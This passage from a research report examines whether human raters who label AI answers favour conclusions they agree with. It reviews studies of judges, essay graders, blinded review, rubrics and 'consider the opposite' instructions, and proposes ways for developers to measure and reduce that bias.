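| Law students | 8 ± 20 | 15 ± 18 | 12 ± 14 |
| Lawyers | −1 ± 22 | 5 ± 19 | 2 ± 14 |
| Judges | −6 ± 20 | −5 ± 14 | −5 ± 12 |

The judges and lawyers had strong opinions too. When the researchers asked how dangerous things such as global warming and legal marijuana were, members of both groups disagreed with one another along the same lines as the public. Their outlooks seemed to affect what they thought about politics but not how they read a statute.

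The margins of error for the professionals are wide, however. The results were 20 times more probable if judges had no bias than if they had a bias of 10 points, but only about three times more probable than if they had a bias of 5 points, so a small bias is still possible. The students' result is even less certain, because it isn't statistically different from zero or from the public's. Kahan and colleagues think the most likely figure for students is about half the public's.

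### Professional judgement and its limits

Kahan and colleagues attribute the result to what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense". Through training and experience, lawyers learn to recognise a new dispute as an example of a familiar type, which directs their attention to the features that matter. Expert chess players similarly see at a glance that a position resembles others that gave a player an advantage. A lawyer who sees the desert case as a dispute about the meaning of "debris" does not need to consider the defendants' politics.

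If this is right, judges may avoid the white bear problem because they are focused on a different question and don't have to suppress anything. Teaching raters what to look for could then work better than telling them what to ignore.

Careful reasoning alone does not enable people to set aside their beliefs. Kahan and colleagues cite studies in which the people most inclined to think analytically were the most politically divided over issues such as climate change and gun control. Lawyers, whose work requires careful reasoning, disagreed about climate change like everyone else. A developer that hired raters for their general intelligence would therefore have no reason to expect a smaller β on political questions.

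The researchers also considered whether judges' neutrality comes from experience as a judge. Lawyers did about as well, which suggests that legal training and experience are sufficient. But people were not randomly assigned to law school, so those who become and remain lawyers may have differed from the public from the start.

### Where judges do less well

Judges have trouble with inadmissible evidence too. Wistrich and colleagues tested judges on seven scenarios, and in five of them, information the judges should have ignored changed their decisions. That information included a rape complainant's sexual history, a plaintiff's criminal record and a conversation between a lawyer and a client. This happened even when the judges had ruled the information inadmissible themselves. They did ignore what police had learned by violating a defendant's right to a lawyer. They also ignored what a search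 had turned up when deciding whether the police had good grounds for it.

The two studies of judges may be consistent, because judges may be good at ignoring irrelevant information but little better than jurors at ignoring useful information. A plaintiff's criminal record can help show whether the plaintiff is telling the truth, though the law forbids its use. The politics of people who leave water in a desert are irrelevant to whether a container is debris.

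Raters have to set aside both their sympathies and their factual beliefs. Sympathy for one side of a debate has no bearing on whether an answer is clear, so a trained rater might learn to ignore it. But a belief about whether executions deter murder does seem relevant to how good an answer is, and may be as hard for raters to disregard as a criminal record is for jurors.

In an older experiment, Redding and Reppucci (1999) asked judges and law students about research on whether the death penalty deters murder, a question close to the one in this report's running example. Students' opinions of the death penalty influenced whether they would admit the research as evidence, but judges' opinions did not. In both groups, however, opinions and politics influenced whether they thought such research should settle if the death penalty was constitutional.

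Kahan and colleagues do not regard the second result as bias. They argue that deciding whether a punishment is constitutional requires a moral judgement, and that judges with different philosophies can properly reach different answers. They make the same objection to studies that link the votes of real judges to the party of the president who appointed them. Those studies also cover only disputes that reached court, and people seldom litigate a case when the outcome is obvious.

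This is a fair defence of judges, but it limits how far their example applies to AI training. The experiment shows neutrality on questions that the profession has a shared method for answering. In the leaked information case, between 82% and 95% of lawyers in the groups that the researchers expected to disagree ruled the same way, so there was little disagreement for their outlooks to explain. No profession has an agreed method for deciding whether to abolish the death penalty, and judges disagree about it much as other people do.

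Kahan and colleagues also suggest that experts in other fields, such as climate scientists, are probably protected within their own field. The peer review experiments are evidence against this, because Mahoney's referees and Koehler's parapsychologists were judging work in their own specialities and still favoured results they agreed with. The results they were judging could bear on whether the study was sound, whereas the defendants' identity had no bearing on the meaning of the law.

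### What trained raters would need

Trained raters could resemble these judges only if there were a standard that experienced raters applied in the same way whatever their politics. Lawyers learn their standard over years, from statutes, past decisions and practice. The law students had all completed at least one semester, but the best estimate is that they still had about half the public's bias. The labelling contracts that Lambert describes last perhaps six weeks, although some raters move from one contract to the next and may build up experience.

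The standard would also have to make an answer's slant irrelevant. That seems achievable for questions such as "Does the answer cite a source for its figures?" or "Does it respond to the strongest objection?" It is much harder for "Which answer is better?", because the rater may sincerely think that reaching the right conclusion is part of what makes an answer better.

Raters would also need useful feedback. Kahan and colleagues adopt the theory that experts sharpen their judgement by reviewing their successes and failures. A rater can learn from a factual error they missed, but on a moral question the feedback is likely to be whether a supervisor agreed, which would teach the rater the supervisor's opinions. Rising agreement among raters would look like success whether they had improved their judgement or adopted those opinions. To tell which had happened, a developer could run a reversed-conclusion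 experiment before and after the training and check whether β had fallen.

Finally, the training would have to cover the kind of answer being rated. Judges' neutrality on statutes did not extend to global warming, so practice at rating computer code or summaries may not help raters set aside their beliefs about abortion. Teachers and examiners who grade essays do work closer to a rater's, and many use a written standard for what earns each mark.

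## Essay grading, blind review and scoring rubrics

Essay graders, like AI raters, judge the quality of finished arguments, often on subjects they already have opinions about. Schools and journals have tried hiding information from the people judging, or replacing an overall verdict with specific criteria. Both remedies require less self-control than an instruction to disregard something.

### Do graders reward essays they agree with?

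*Do professors favor liberal students?* (Woodzicka, Boudreau and Hayne, 2024) describes an experiment by Musgrave and Rom (2015) on partisan bias in grading. Instructors graded political essays that strongly supported either the Republican or the Democratic Party, and were told whether the student was a Republican or a Democrat. Liberal instructors did not give conservative students lower grades or liberal students higher ones.

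This study is the closest that grading research comes to a reversed-conclusion experiment, and its result differs from those in peer review. Woodzicka and colleagues suggest that instructors in such experiments may realize what is being tested and take care to be fair. That would still be encouraging, because it would mean that graders can limit their tendency to favor essays they agree with when they notice the risk. Instructors who regularly grade partisan arguments may also share a standard for judging them, as judges do for statutes.

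Woodzicka and colleagues used a subtler cue. They showed 98 professors a short argument by a student named Olivia for keeping university dining halls open all day and night. Half saw a photograph of her with pink-streaked hair and a nose ring, and half saw her with a bun and pearls. The professors guessed that the pink-haired student was more liberal but did not rate her logic significantly differently. The 25 conservative professors gave the student with the bun 4.17 out of 6 for logic and the pink-haired student 3.56, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a group. Because the argument was the same in both versions and unrelated to party politics, the experiment tested whether professors favour certain kinds of student rather than certain conclusions.

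Surveys of real grades cover far more students. The American Educational Research Association's *Study Snapshot* (2019) summarises an analysis of grades that more than 7,200 American students reported in their first and fourth years of college. With test scores and background held equal, the most liberal student would have a 0.16-point advantage over the most conservative on a seven-point scale. The researchers thought colleges might simply suit liberal students better, since conservative students had earned higher high school grades than their test scores predicted.

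A gap that small could still result from a large agreement effect, because professors often don't know what their students believe and most coursework doesn't reveal it. Suppose that one in ten of a student's grades came from work that revealed a political view. Bias would have to change each of those grades by about 1.6 points to produce the entire gap. The survey results would look the same if there were a tiny bias in every grade, or no bias at all.

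An earlier study by the sociologist Markus Kemmelmeier compared grades by academic field. *Classroom bias doesn't affect grades* (2006), an article in the student newspaper The Eagle, reported that students' politics had no effect on their grades in fields such as anthropology, where critics would most expect liberal bias. Conservative students did better in business and economics, perhaps because those subjects interested them more. These comparisons are also based on students' beliefs, which students who expect a hostile reader can hide in their essays.

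### Grading style by professors' party

Bar and Zussman (2012), in *Partisan Grading*, found that Republican and Democratic professors graded differently. They matched voter registration records to 59,874 grades that 417 professors gave at an elite American university between 2000 and 2004. Only 27 of the professors were Republicans. Republicans gave an A+ 8.0% of the time and a grade below C 6.2% of the time, compared with 3.5% and 4.0% for Democrats.

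The difference depended on students' ability, as measured by the SAT, a college admission test. On a grading scale with a maximum of 4.3, a student with the lowest SAT score in the data could expect a grade 0.54 points lower from a Republican professor than from a Democratic one, while a student with a perfect score could expect a grade 0.30 points higher. Relative to White students, Black students also received grades 0.22 points lower from Republican professors than from Democratic ones.

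None of this shows an agreement effect, because Bar and Zussman had no record of what the students believed or wrote. They compared professors by party but didn't compare essays by conclusion. A professor who is hard on weak work and generous to strong work may treat both sides of a dispute alike, in which case β is zero. The differences in grades may not come from marking at all, because Republican and Democratic professors may teach differently and so get different work from the same students. Woodzicka and colleagues cite this study as evidence that professors don't favour students who share their politics, but it can't support that claim either.

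Differences in grading style do less harm to preference labels than to grades. A strict rater takes the same amount off both answers, and a rater who uses the whole scale pushes them further apart, but neither changes which answer is ahead. A rater's agreement with one answer's conclusion can change the order. Style matters when a developer compares scores from different raters, such as the 1-to-7 scores OpenAI collected for InstructGPT. If conservatives were stricter raters and happened to see more answers in favour of abolishing the death penalty, those answers would get lower scores even if no rater was biased against their conclusion.

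### Why professors may have less reason for bias than referees

al-Gharbi, in *(Why) Liberal Faculty Don't Discriminate Against Conservative Students in Grading*, tries to explain why professors might be fair to undergraduates and biased against colleagues. He argues that professors dislike arguing over grades, expect most students to leave academia, and put students' opinions down to youth and inexperience. A colleague on the other side is harder to dismiss, may stay for decades, and can damage the standing of one's own research. His essay is an argument from incentives and he did not test it, but it fits the contrast between Musgrave and Rom's instructors and Mahoney's referees.

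Like a professor grading an essay, an AI rater can dislike an answer without seeing it as a threat to their career. But professors have reasons to be lenient that raters lack, because students can complain about low marks and fill in teaching evaluations. A rater may also see more at stake in an answer than in a student's essay, since a model trained on the rater's label could repeat the same view to millions of people.

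### Hiding the author's name

Blinding removes a bias by withholding the information that triggers it. Many journals and conferences conceal authors' names from reviewers for this reason. Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, tested the practice on all 530 submissions to a conference on judgement and decision making. According to INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), the researchers recruited more than 100 reviewers and randomly assigned half to see the authors' names. At least three reviewers from each group rated every submission.

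Reviewers who saw the names favored submissions with senior co-authors and disadvantaged those with Asian first authors. Male first authors received slightly higher ratings either way, but the gap was somewhat larger when names were hidden. The study's supplement, *Single- vs. double-blind review*, reports that blinding's effects on gender, race and seniority gaps are no longer statistically significant after a standard correction for running many tests. The researchers considered that correction unnecessary because they were estimating the size of each effect, but the estimates are uncertain.

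Differences between individual reviewers mattered more than blinding. Only 40% of the submissions that ranked highest with one set of reviewers also ranked highest with the other. The conference accepted 108 talks, about a fifth of the submissions, so two unrelated lists of that length would overlap by about 20%. Pleskac and colleagues still recommend hiding names because showing them did little to make the ratings more reliable or better at predicting which work succeeded. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) reports that they also suggest choosing among the best submissions by lottery.

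Developers can already do the equivalent of hiding an author's name easily, by not telling raters which model wrote an answer. This stops a rater from favouring a company they like, but it doesn't affect β, because the rater can still see what the answer concludes.

### Hiding the source of a claim

The name attached to a claim can change how even experts judge it. Javdani and Chang asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with statements by prominent economists. For each statement, they randomly named a mainstream source, a less mainstream one, or none. Agreement was lower with a less mainstream source or no source than with a mainstream one. Yet 82% of the economists said people should judge a statement only by its content.

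Javdani and Chang found that the source affected economists who specialised in the topic about as much as those who didn't. A reader who knows little about a subject may reasonably trust a well-known expert, but specialists should have needed the name less. The result also shows that sincerely believing in a rule does little to guarantee that an evaluator will follow it.

A developer could hide the names of the sources in AI answers while raters score clarity and reasoning, then reveal them for the accuracy score. If an answer about deterrence relies on a campaign group's figures, a rater who distrusts the group might then read its argument more fairly, though they could still recognise its position. Removing the sources altogether would be a poor remedy, because raters need them to check accuracy and the answer should lose marks if the figures are wrong.

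### Hiding the party

Political scientists often pay people to classify statements from party manifestos, and these coders usually have strong expectations about what each party thinks. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2018) tested how far such expectations affect coding, in an experiment described in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024). Ten coders read 200 statements on immigration from Austrian manifestos and marked each as positive, negative or neutral. Each statement appeared with one of four party labels or no label, chosen at random. For example, a coder might see "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" or the same sentence beginning "We Greens".

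The Green label made coders 22 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive. The far-right Freedom Party's label made them more likely to call it negative, and the two centrist parties' labels had no detectable effect. Vallejo Vera and Driggers then gave the same task to four language models from OpenAI and Meta. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how much each label multiplied the odds of a more positive classification compared with no label. A value of 1 means no effect.

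| Label on the statement | Human coders | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 2.9 | 8.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | 0.4 | 0.06 |

The labels had more effect on the models by this measure, and even the centrist parties' labels made a difference. This may be partly because the models classified the same text more consistently than people do, which makes any shift stand out more in this kind of estimate. By a more cautious estimate, the Green label's effect on the models was 13.9 points, less than its effect on the human coders. The models are also old now, but replacing human raters with AI judges still does not remove the need to hide party labels.

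These figures don't take the coders' own politics into account, so they measure the effect of the party label rather than of agreement with the party. Using the label can be sensible, since "modern and objective" is vague and the party's name helps explain what it means. But it causes a problem when researchers use the classifications to work out where parties stand. If coders mark a statement as hostile to immigration partly because they know the Freedom Party is hostile to it, the researchers will count that knowledge as new evidence. Similarly, a rater who guesses an AI answer's politics from its vocabulary could let that guess affect the rating, and researchers can't remove the vocabulary without rewriting the answer.

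### Judging the method before the result

Blinding is limited as a remedy for the agreement effect because a rater who has to judge the whole answer must see its conclusion. Names, sources and party labels can be hidden because they are separate from the work.

The nearest substitute is to have reviewers judge the work before they see its conclusion. Some journals do this with registered reports, in which referees assess a study's question and planned method before the researchers collect data. The journal then agrees in principle to publish the study whatever the results. Mahoney's referees who saw no results recommended his manuscript about as warmly as those who saw welcome results, which suggests that registered reports would mainly protect studies with unwelcome results.

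If readers have to record a score for a study's method before seeing its result, the result can't affect that score. This also weakens the best justification for rating studies higher when their results match the reader's beliefs, which is that an unlikely result is a reason to doubt the study.

A developer could break each AI answer into its factual claims and have raters check them one at a time. For example, a rater might see only a source and the claim it is cited for, that murder rates are higher in states with the death penalty than in states without it. The rater would mark the claim as supported or unsupported before learning what the answer concluded. A second rater could then judge the complete answer but could not change those marks.

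Checking claims separately works best when an answer rests mostly on facts, as in one about the causes of global warming. It works less well for moral arguments, such as those about the death penalty. A rater can guess which side a claim about murder rates will support, and the claim that the state should never kill is itself the conclusion, or close to it. Checking claims separately also misses what an answer leaves out. Every statement in a one-sided case for abolishing the death penalty may be true, and only someone who reads the whole answer will see that it never mentions victims' families.

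### Quinn's experiment on rubrics

A rubric lists what work must do to earn each mark. The education researcher David Quinn tested whether using one could reduce racial bias, in an experiment he described in Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*. He asked 1,549 American teachers to grade a short piece of writing by a second-grade boy about his weekend. A randomly chosen half read a version in which the boy's brother was called Dashawn, which suggested that the writer was Black. The others read an otherwise identical version in which the brother was called Connor, which suggested that the writer was White.

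Teachers first rated the writing on a seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", with no explanation of the levels. About 35% of those who saw the name "Connor" rated it at grade level or above, compared with about 30% of those who saw "Dashawn", a gap of 4.7 percentage points. The same teachers then used a four-point rubric to rate how well the boy "recounts an event", and could not go back to change their first answer. About 37% of each group gave one of the top two ratings on the rubric.

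Quinn found no link between the bias on the vague scale and the racial attitudes he measured afterwards, though he notes that his attitude tests may have been too weak, or the sample too small, to find one. If there was no link, a school could not have prevented the bias by removing the teachers with the worst attitudes. The rubric, however, appeared to prevent it without anyone's attitude changing.

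The experiment is less conclusive about the rubric than the near-zero gap suggests. With roughly 775 teachers in each group, each gap has a margin of error of almost 5 points, so the true gap under the rubric could be zero or nearly as large as the one on the vague scale. Every teacher also used the rubric second, so practice or second thoughts could have helped narrow the gap. Quinn points out that the two scales had different numbers of points, that the task was simple and had no time limit, and that earlier research found rubrics don't make grading more consistent unless teachers learn how to use them.

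He thought his results might apply better to anonymous scoring of exam essays than to teachers grading their own pupils. AI rating resembles exam scoring in that raters don't know the author and usually judge each text once.

### Whether a rubric would reduce an agreement effect

Quinn's rubric replaced a vague question with a narrow one. To judge whether a text is at grade level, teachers must decide what a second-grader should manage, and expectations about Black children can influence that decision. With the rubric, they judge whether the text recounts an event with some detail, which they can check by reading it, and the brother's name has no bearing on the answer.

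An answer's conclusion is harder to separate from the grading criteria than its writer's race is. A teacher doesn't think a child's race makes a story less detailed, but a rater who opposes the death penalty may sincerely think any argument for it must contain a bad step. If raters have to score whether the reasoning is sound, that belief will affect the score. In peer review, the effect of reviewers' beliefs was smaller on specific criteria in Abramowitz's and Koehler's experiments, but not in Mahoney's.

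The difference probably depends on whether a rater can check a criterion against the text. A rubric may also help with selective scrutiny, which blinding can't touch. If Mahoney's form had asked every referee whether the number of children was consistent throughout, those who liked the results would have had to look for his accidental mistake too. Criteria for an answer about abolishing the death penalty might include these:

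| Criterion | What the rater does | Room for the rater's own view |
|---|---|---|
| The sources support the figures | Opens each source and compares | Little |
| The answer covers deterrence, wrongful convictions and victims' families | Looks for each topic | Little |
| The answer gives the best argument for the other side | Decides which argument is best | Some |
| The conclusion follows from the reasons | Judges the reasoning | A great deal |

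The person who writes the rubric can also introduce bias. For a question about the death penalty, a rubric that required answers to mention wrongful convictions but not victims' families would favour answers for abolition, even if raters applied it fairly. A developer can check for this by rewriting a good answer to support the other side and seeing whether it could still earn full marks. An answer that denies global warming should not earn full marks, because the rubric should reward the accurate conclusion. If the rubric states that conclusion, raters who doubt the evidence don't have to decide the question themselves.

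Raters also need to score only the criteria, because if they then pick the better answer overall, they can ignore those scores. A developer can instead calculate the total from fixed weights. The effect of agreement on the total is then the weighted sum of the criteria's β values. If the four criteria above each make up a quarter of the total, and agreement adds one point to the reasoning score and nothing to the others, it adds a quarter of a point to the total.

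That protection disappears when the answers are close. Modern models often produce two answers that both cite sound figures, cover every topic and present the other side well. The first three scores are then equal, and the score for reasoning decides which answer wins, however little weight it has. A rater who adds a point for reasoning because they agree with the answer will then reverse the label as often as a rater who has no rubric and separates the answers only by their reasoning. Allowing ties would help, as would requiring raters who mark down the reasoning to quote the step that fails.

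A rubric that doesn't remove the effect of raters' beliefs can still show a developer which scores those beliefs affect. If raters score each criterion separately, the developer might find that supporters and opponents of the death penalty agree about sources and topics and differ only about reasoning. The developer could then rewrite the reasoning criterion or find a better way to collect that judgement.

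A direct test could use Quinn's design but reverse the answer's conclusion instead of changing the brother's name. Half the raters would give an overall score and the other half would use a rubric, so that nobody's first rating could influence a second. If agreeing with an answer normally raises its score by half a standard deviation, a study with about 500 people, each rating one answer, would have an 80% chance of detecting the rubric's effect if it removed this bias entirely. If the rubric only halved the bias, the study would need about 2,000 people.

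## Instructions to be fair and to consider the opposite

Developers can ask raters to approach a decision differently without using a rubric to change what they have to decide. Such an instruction costs almost nothing, and Google already forbids its search raters to use their personal opinions. But judges' instructions to jurors to disregard evidence work only partly, and experiments in psychology suggest that an instruction's effect depends largely on whether it gives people a method.

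### Two instructions for the same evidence

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested ways to reduce the bias found in the 1979 death penalty experiment, which two of them had worked on. They again gave people with strong views evidence on whether executions deter murder. Stafford, in *How to overcome bias*, describes the two instructions they compared. The researchers told some participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to think of themselves as a judge or juror weighing all the evidence. They told others, without mentioning fairness, to ask themselves at each step "whether you would have made the same high or low evaluations" if exactly the same study had come out the other way.

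The people told to be fair were as biased as those in the original experiment, and each side thought the evidence supported its own view. The people told to consider the opposite no longer rated the study they agreed with as the better one, and their opinions did not become more extreme.

Considering the opposite also worked better in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Across the two experiments, Lord and colleagues prompted people to do this either with an explicit instruction or with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

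Stafford writes that considering the opposite completely overcame the bias, but in their own summary the researchers claim only that it had a "greater corrective effect" than asking for fairness. The two experiments had 150 participants in total, so each group was small, and a modest agreement effect could have remained undetected.

Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. If they were told to ask themselves whether they would have marked the opposite result the same way, they could easily work out that the marks should match. They could then have given both studies similar marks without examining either more carefully. If a developer's raters did this, β would fall to zero, but the developer would also lose their judgement of quality. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to vary the quality of the work as well as its conclusion, as Koehler did with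 his telepathy studies.

### Why a question may work better than an appeal

Stafford sets out two explanations of the bias. People may want a certain conclusion, in which case giving them a reason to be fair should help, or they may never think to ask certain questions, in which case prompting them with those questions should help. The 1984 results fit the second explanation better, since asking people to be impartial changed nothing.

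An opponent of the death penalty might read a study that compares neighbouring states and finds no deterrence. The method looks fine to them, so an instruction to be fair gives them no reason to look harder. If they then imagine the same comparison showing that executions prevent murders, they may notice at once that neighbouring states differ in policing and poverty, which weakens the study they were about to approve. Imagining the opposite result leads them to scrutinise work they agree with, where Mahoney's referees tended to miss the mistake in the number of children.

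A rater who follows this instruction runs a small reversed-conclusion experiment in their head. The difference between the mark they gave and the mark they imagine giving to the opposite conclusion is their own estimate of β, which may be inaccurate. They may also decide that the difference is justified, because a surprising result can be a reason to doubt a study, and the instruction doesn't specify when it is.

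The results also do not rule out motive. Wanting one side to win might bias people by stopping them from asking hard questions about evidence they welcome. If so, asking them to consider the opposite would help even if motive caused the bias.

### Later tests

Considering the opposite has reduced other biases too. One is anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate toward it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the inevitable anchoring effect*, found that experts resisted anchoring better after listing arguments against the number. Other researchers have reduced overconfidence, and the feeling of having known something all along, by asking people to imagine that an alternative was true. These results make the 1984 finding more believable, but it is easier for people to argue against a number they were shown than against their own convictions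 about the death penalty.

The closest large test of an instruction on political evidence used different wording. In *Does “putting on your thinking cap” reduce myside bias*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2019) recruited supporters and opponents of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010. Each participant read one of two versions of a news article about a study of the law's effect on young adults' access to health care. One version reported that access had improved and the other reported no improvement, but they were otherwise identical. Participants then rated the study on six statements, such as whether it was convincing and carefully done, using a seven-point scale.

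As a warm-up, some participants took a scientific reasoning test with 11 short problems. In the third experiment, another group took the test and also received instructions to apply their scientific thinking skills to the quality of the science and the strength of the evidence, and to say what they thought of "this one study". The table gives β, the average rating of agreeable evidence minus that of disagreeable evidence, in points.

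| Experiment | No warm-up | Warm-up | Warm-up and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (605 people) | 0.18 | 0.31 | – |
| Second (870 people) | 0.66 | 0.65 | – |
| Third (824 people) | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

The warm-up alone had no detectable effect on the bias in any experiment. With instructions, the bias was less than half as large as in the group given neither the warm-up nor instructions. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. Given the spread of the ratings, the true reduction could be anything from a small part of the bias to all of it.

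Drummond and Fischhoff conclude that people need an explicit signal to use their skills. The comparison with the untreated group makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. In the third experiment, the group with instructions was only 0.10 points less biased than the group with the warm-up alone, with a margin of error of about 0.4. Nobody received the instructions without the warm-up, so the experiment can't show what the instructions would do by themselves.

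In the second and third experiments, participants also chose the best criticism of the study from three options. They did this equally well whether or not they agreed with the result, yet they still rated studies higher when they agreed with the results. Unlike Mahoney's referees, who could choose whether to look for mistakes, all of these participants had to look. Raters can apparently recognise a flaw in work they agree with when they are asked about it, and still rate the work generously.

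### Syllogisms and belief

Prior beliefs should arguably count when people rate a study, but not when they solve logic problems. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Here is an example: every punishment that kills innocent people should be abolished; the death penalty should be abolished; therefore the death penalty kills innocent people. This argument is invalid because a punishment might deserve abolition for some other reason, but someone who believes the conclusion may still call it valid.

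*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) found that both logic and belief substantially affected people's answers, and that belief mattered more when the argument was invalid. If the same holds for AI answers, raters will be worse at catching bad arguments for conclusions they like than at recognising good arguments for conclusions they dislike.

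In 1992 Evans and three other psychologists reported success in countering belief bias with instructions stressing that a valid conclusion must follow necessarily from the premises. Evans and colleagues ran three more experiments in 1994. In the first, belief affected answers despite the same emphasis on necessity. The second repeated the 1992 procedure exactly, and belief still had a significant effect. In the third, elaborate instructions that never mentioned logical necessity did reduce the effect of belief. They concluded from all the results that detailed instructions can reduce belief bias without eliminating it.

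Instructions that work in one experiment but fail in an exact repetition are a weak basis for a rating guideline. Heit and Rotello also found, when they repeated one of these experiments in 2014, that instructions changed how readily people called an argument valid, but not how well they told valid arguments from invalid ones. Raters who changed in this way might favour their own side less but still judge reasoning poorly.

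*Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes* reports two studies in which people learned the law of large numbers, the principle that bigger samples give more reliable averages, and then judged everyday arguments. After training, their beliefs no longer biased their written justifications of how strong an argument was, but still biased their ratings on a scale. People who rate AI answers usually use a scale, so training that improves their explanations may leave their ratings biased, and a supervisor who reads only the explanations won't notice.

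### Paying for accuracy and thinking harder

*Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science* (Colombo, Bucher and Inbar, 2015) tested whether people set their beliefs aside when paid to, as a developer might hope raters would. Participants read invented reports of scientific studies. Half the reports supported morally offensive claims, such as that men are more successful than women because they are more capable. The others supported neutral claims, such as that eating breakfast helps people keep a healthy weight. In a first experiment, 101 people rated the offensive reports about 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than the neutral ones on most of the five questions.

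In the second experiment, the researchers told 71 of 141 students that experts had agreed on the most accurate ratings, and promised them extra money for matching the experts. There were no experts, and the researchers paid no bonus. Students again found the offensive reports less plausible, and the promise of money did not detectably change that. The promise made students more generous to both kinds of report on three of the five questions.

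This is limited evidence that payment fails. On three of the questions, the researchers detected no bias that an incentive could remove. For plausibility, the gap between neutral and offensive reports was 0.19 points among students who expected a bonus and 0.33 among the others. The study could have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers also tried to choose equally credible claims, but in their preliminary survey the claim about breakfast scored 3.85 out of 5 for credibility and none of the others scored above 2.05. Some of the gap may therefore come from reasonable prior beliefs rather than from how offensive the reports were.

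Colombo and colleagues explain their result with an idea from the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who argued that wanting to be accurate helps only people who have a better way of reasoning and can use it at will. This matches the 1984 finding that asking people to be fair did not reduce their bias, while asking them to consider the opposite did.

Paying raters for correct answers is also difficult on contested questions. A developer can pay raters for correctly naming the capital of Australia because it knows the answer. If the question is whether to abolish the death penalty, it could pay them only for matching experts or other raters, so they would earn most by guessing the majority's opinion.

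More thinking doesn't reliably reduce bias either. In Drummond and Fischhoff's experiments, people with higher scores for scientific reasoning judged evidence more harshly in general, but they were just as biased as others in the first experiment and more biased in the third.

### Crowd workers with strong opinions

Some of these experiments paid crowd workers to judge reports of scientific studies. In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju instead gave crowd workers a labelling task, the kind of work that often supplies training data. The workers read statements on ten controversial topics, including abortion and capital punishment, and marked the wording of each as biased or neutral. They had guidelines and several examples of each kind. For every topic, two statements supported one side and two supported the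 other. Afterwards, the workers gave their own opinions on the topics.

The researchers expected workers to call a statement neutral more often when they agreed with it. For example, someone who wants abortion to be illegal might consider a sentence that calls it murder neutral. The follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (2019), supports the concern that workers' opinions can lower the quality of such labels, even though the task has written rules.

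Hube and colleagues proposed three remedies: balancing workers with different opinions, giving less weight to strongly biased workers, and making workers aware of their bias. Only the last is an instruction, and its chance of working depends on how specific it is. According to Drummond and Fischhoff, reviews of research on other biases found that warning people about a bias or describing it to them had little effect, while feedback and changes to the task showed more promise. A general reminder that opinions can distort labels is close to the appeal for fairness that failed in 1984. A prompt that showed workers the statements they had marked as neutral, next to the opinions they had given, would at least help them see which labels to recheck.

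### Changing a belief instead of setting it aside

Sometimes a developer can correct a rater's belief itself. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar and colleagues asked people to choose between paired clips of a simulated self-driving car. One clip in each pair showed faster driving with less room for error, and the other showed slower, safer driving. All the driving was legal. Which clip is better depends partly on the car's abilities. For example, a short route along a cliff edge suits only a car that never slips.

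Before rating, one group watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws and overtaking smoothly, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. The final analysis covered 46 people in each group and used only the choices they were extremely confident about. People who had seen the crash preferred safer driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would make the safer choices about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed detectably from the people who saw no video, so it isn't clear which video had the larger effect.

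A short video could do this because the participants had never seen the car before, so they had no settled opinion of it or loyalty to it, and the video showed directly how it drove. A person's view of the death penalty may rest on years of argument, on religion or on friends' opinions, and no single clip could address all of that.

The developer can test the car and tell raters what it finds. The researchers recommend this, and they also recommend updating raters as the system improves. The developer has no comparable test of whether executions are wrong, so changing raters' minds on that question would only replace their opinion with its own. The causes of global warming fall between these cases, because a developer can give raters good evidence but some will distrust it.

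### Two instructions for an AI rater

A developer who wanted to appeal to raters' fairness might write:

> Be as objective as you can. Do not let your personal or political opinions affect your rating.

A developer who wanted raters to consider the opposite might write:

> Imagine this answer had argued for the other side in the same way, with sources of the same quality and the same attention to objections. Would you give it the same marks for reasoning and completeness? If not, find the sentence that justifies the difference, or change your mark. Score accuracy separately by checking the sources.

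The evidence suggests that telling raters to be fair would leave β about where it was. Telling them to consider the opposite should reduce it, but nobody has measured by how much in people rating AI answers. The halving in Drummond and Fischhoff's third experiment is a rough guide, although their wording was different. If the instruction halved the average bias found in the partisan-bias experiments, a rater choosing between two equally good answers would pick the one they agree with about 57% of the time instead of 64%.

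The instructions need a separate sentence about accuracy because a rater who felt obliged to treat both sides alike on a factual question, such as the cause of global warming, would give a worse label.

The longer instruction also takes more effort, which raters paid by the task may avoid. Beck (2025) found in *Improving annotation quality* that annotators checking labels were less likely to correct a mistake if they had to supply the right value. Raters told to find a sentence that justifies a lower mark might similarly keep the same mark to save time. Reading the instruction once at the start of a contract is also unlikely to be enough. Reviews cited by Bishop (2026) in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* suggest that when training reduces a bias, the improvement is modest and short-lived.

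Imagining the opposite is also harder for an argument than for a study. A reader can imagine a study with the same method and the opposite result. But to imagine the opposite of a case for abolishing the death penalty, a rater has to come up with different arguments, and one who opposes executions may come up with weak ones. A developer could have a model write the opposing case and show it to the rater, much as Lord and colleagues used materials that made the opposite more noticeable.

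## Opposing advocates and politically mixed panels

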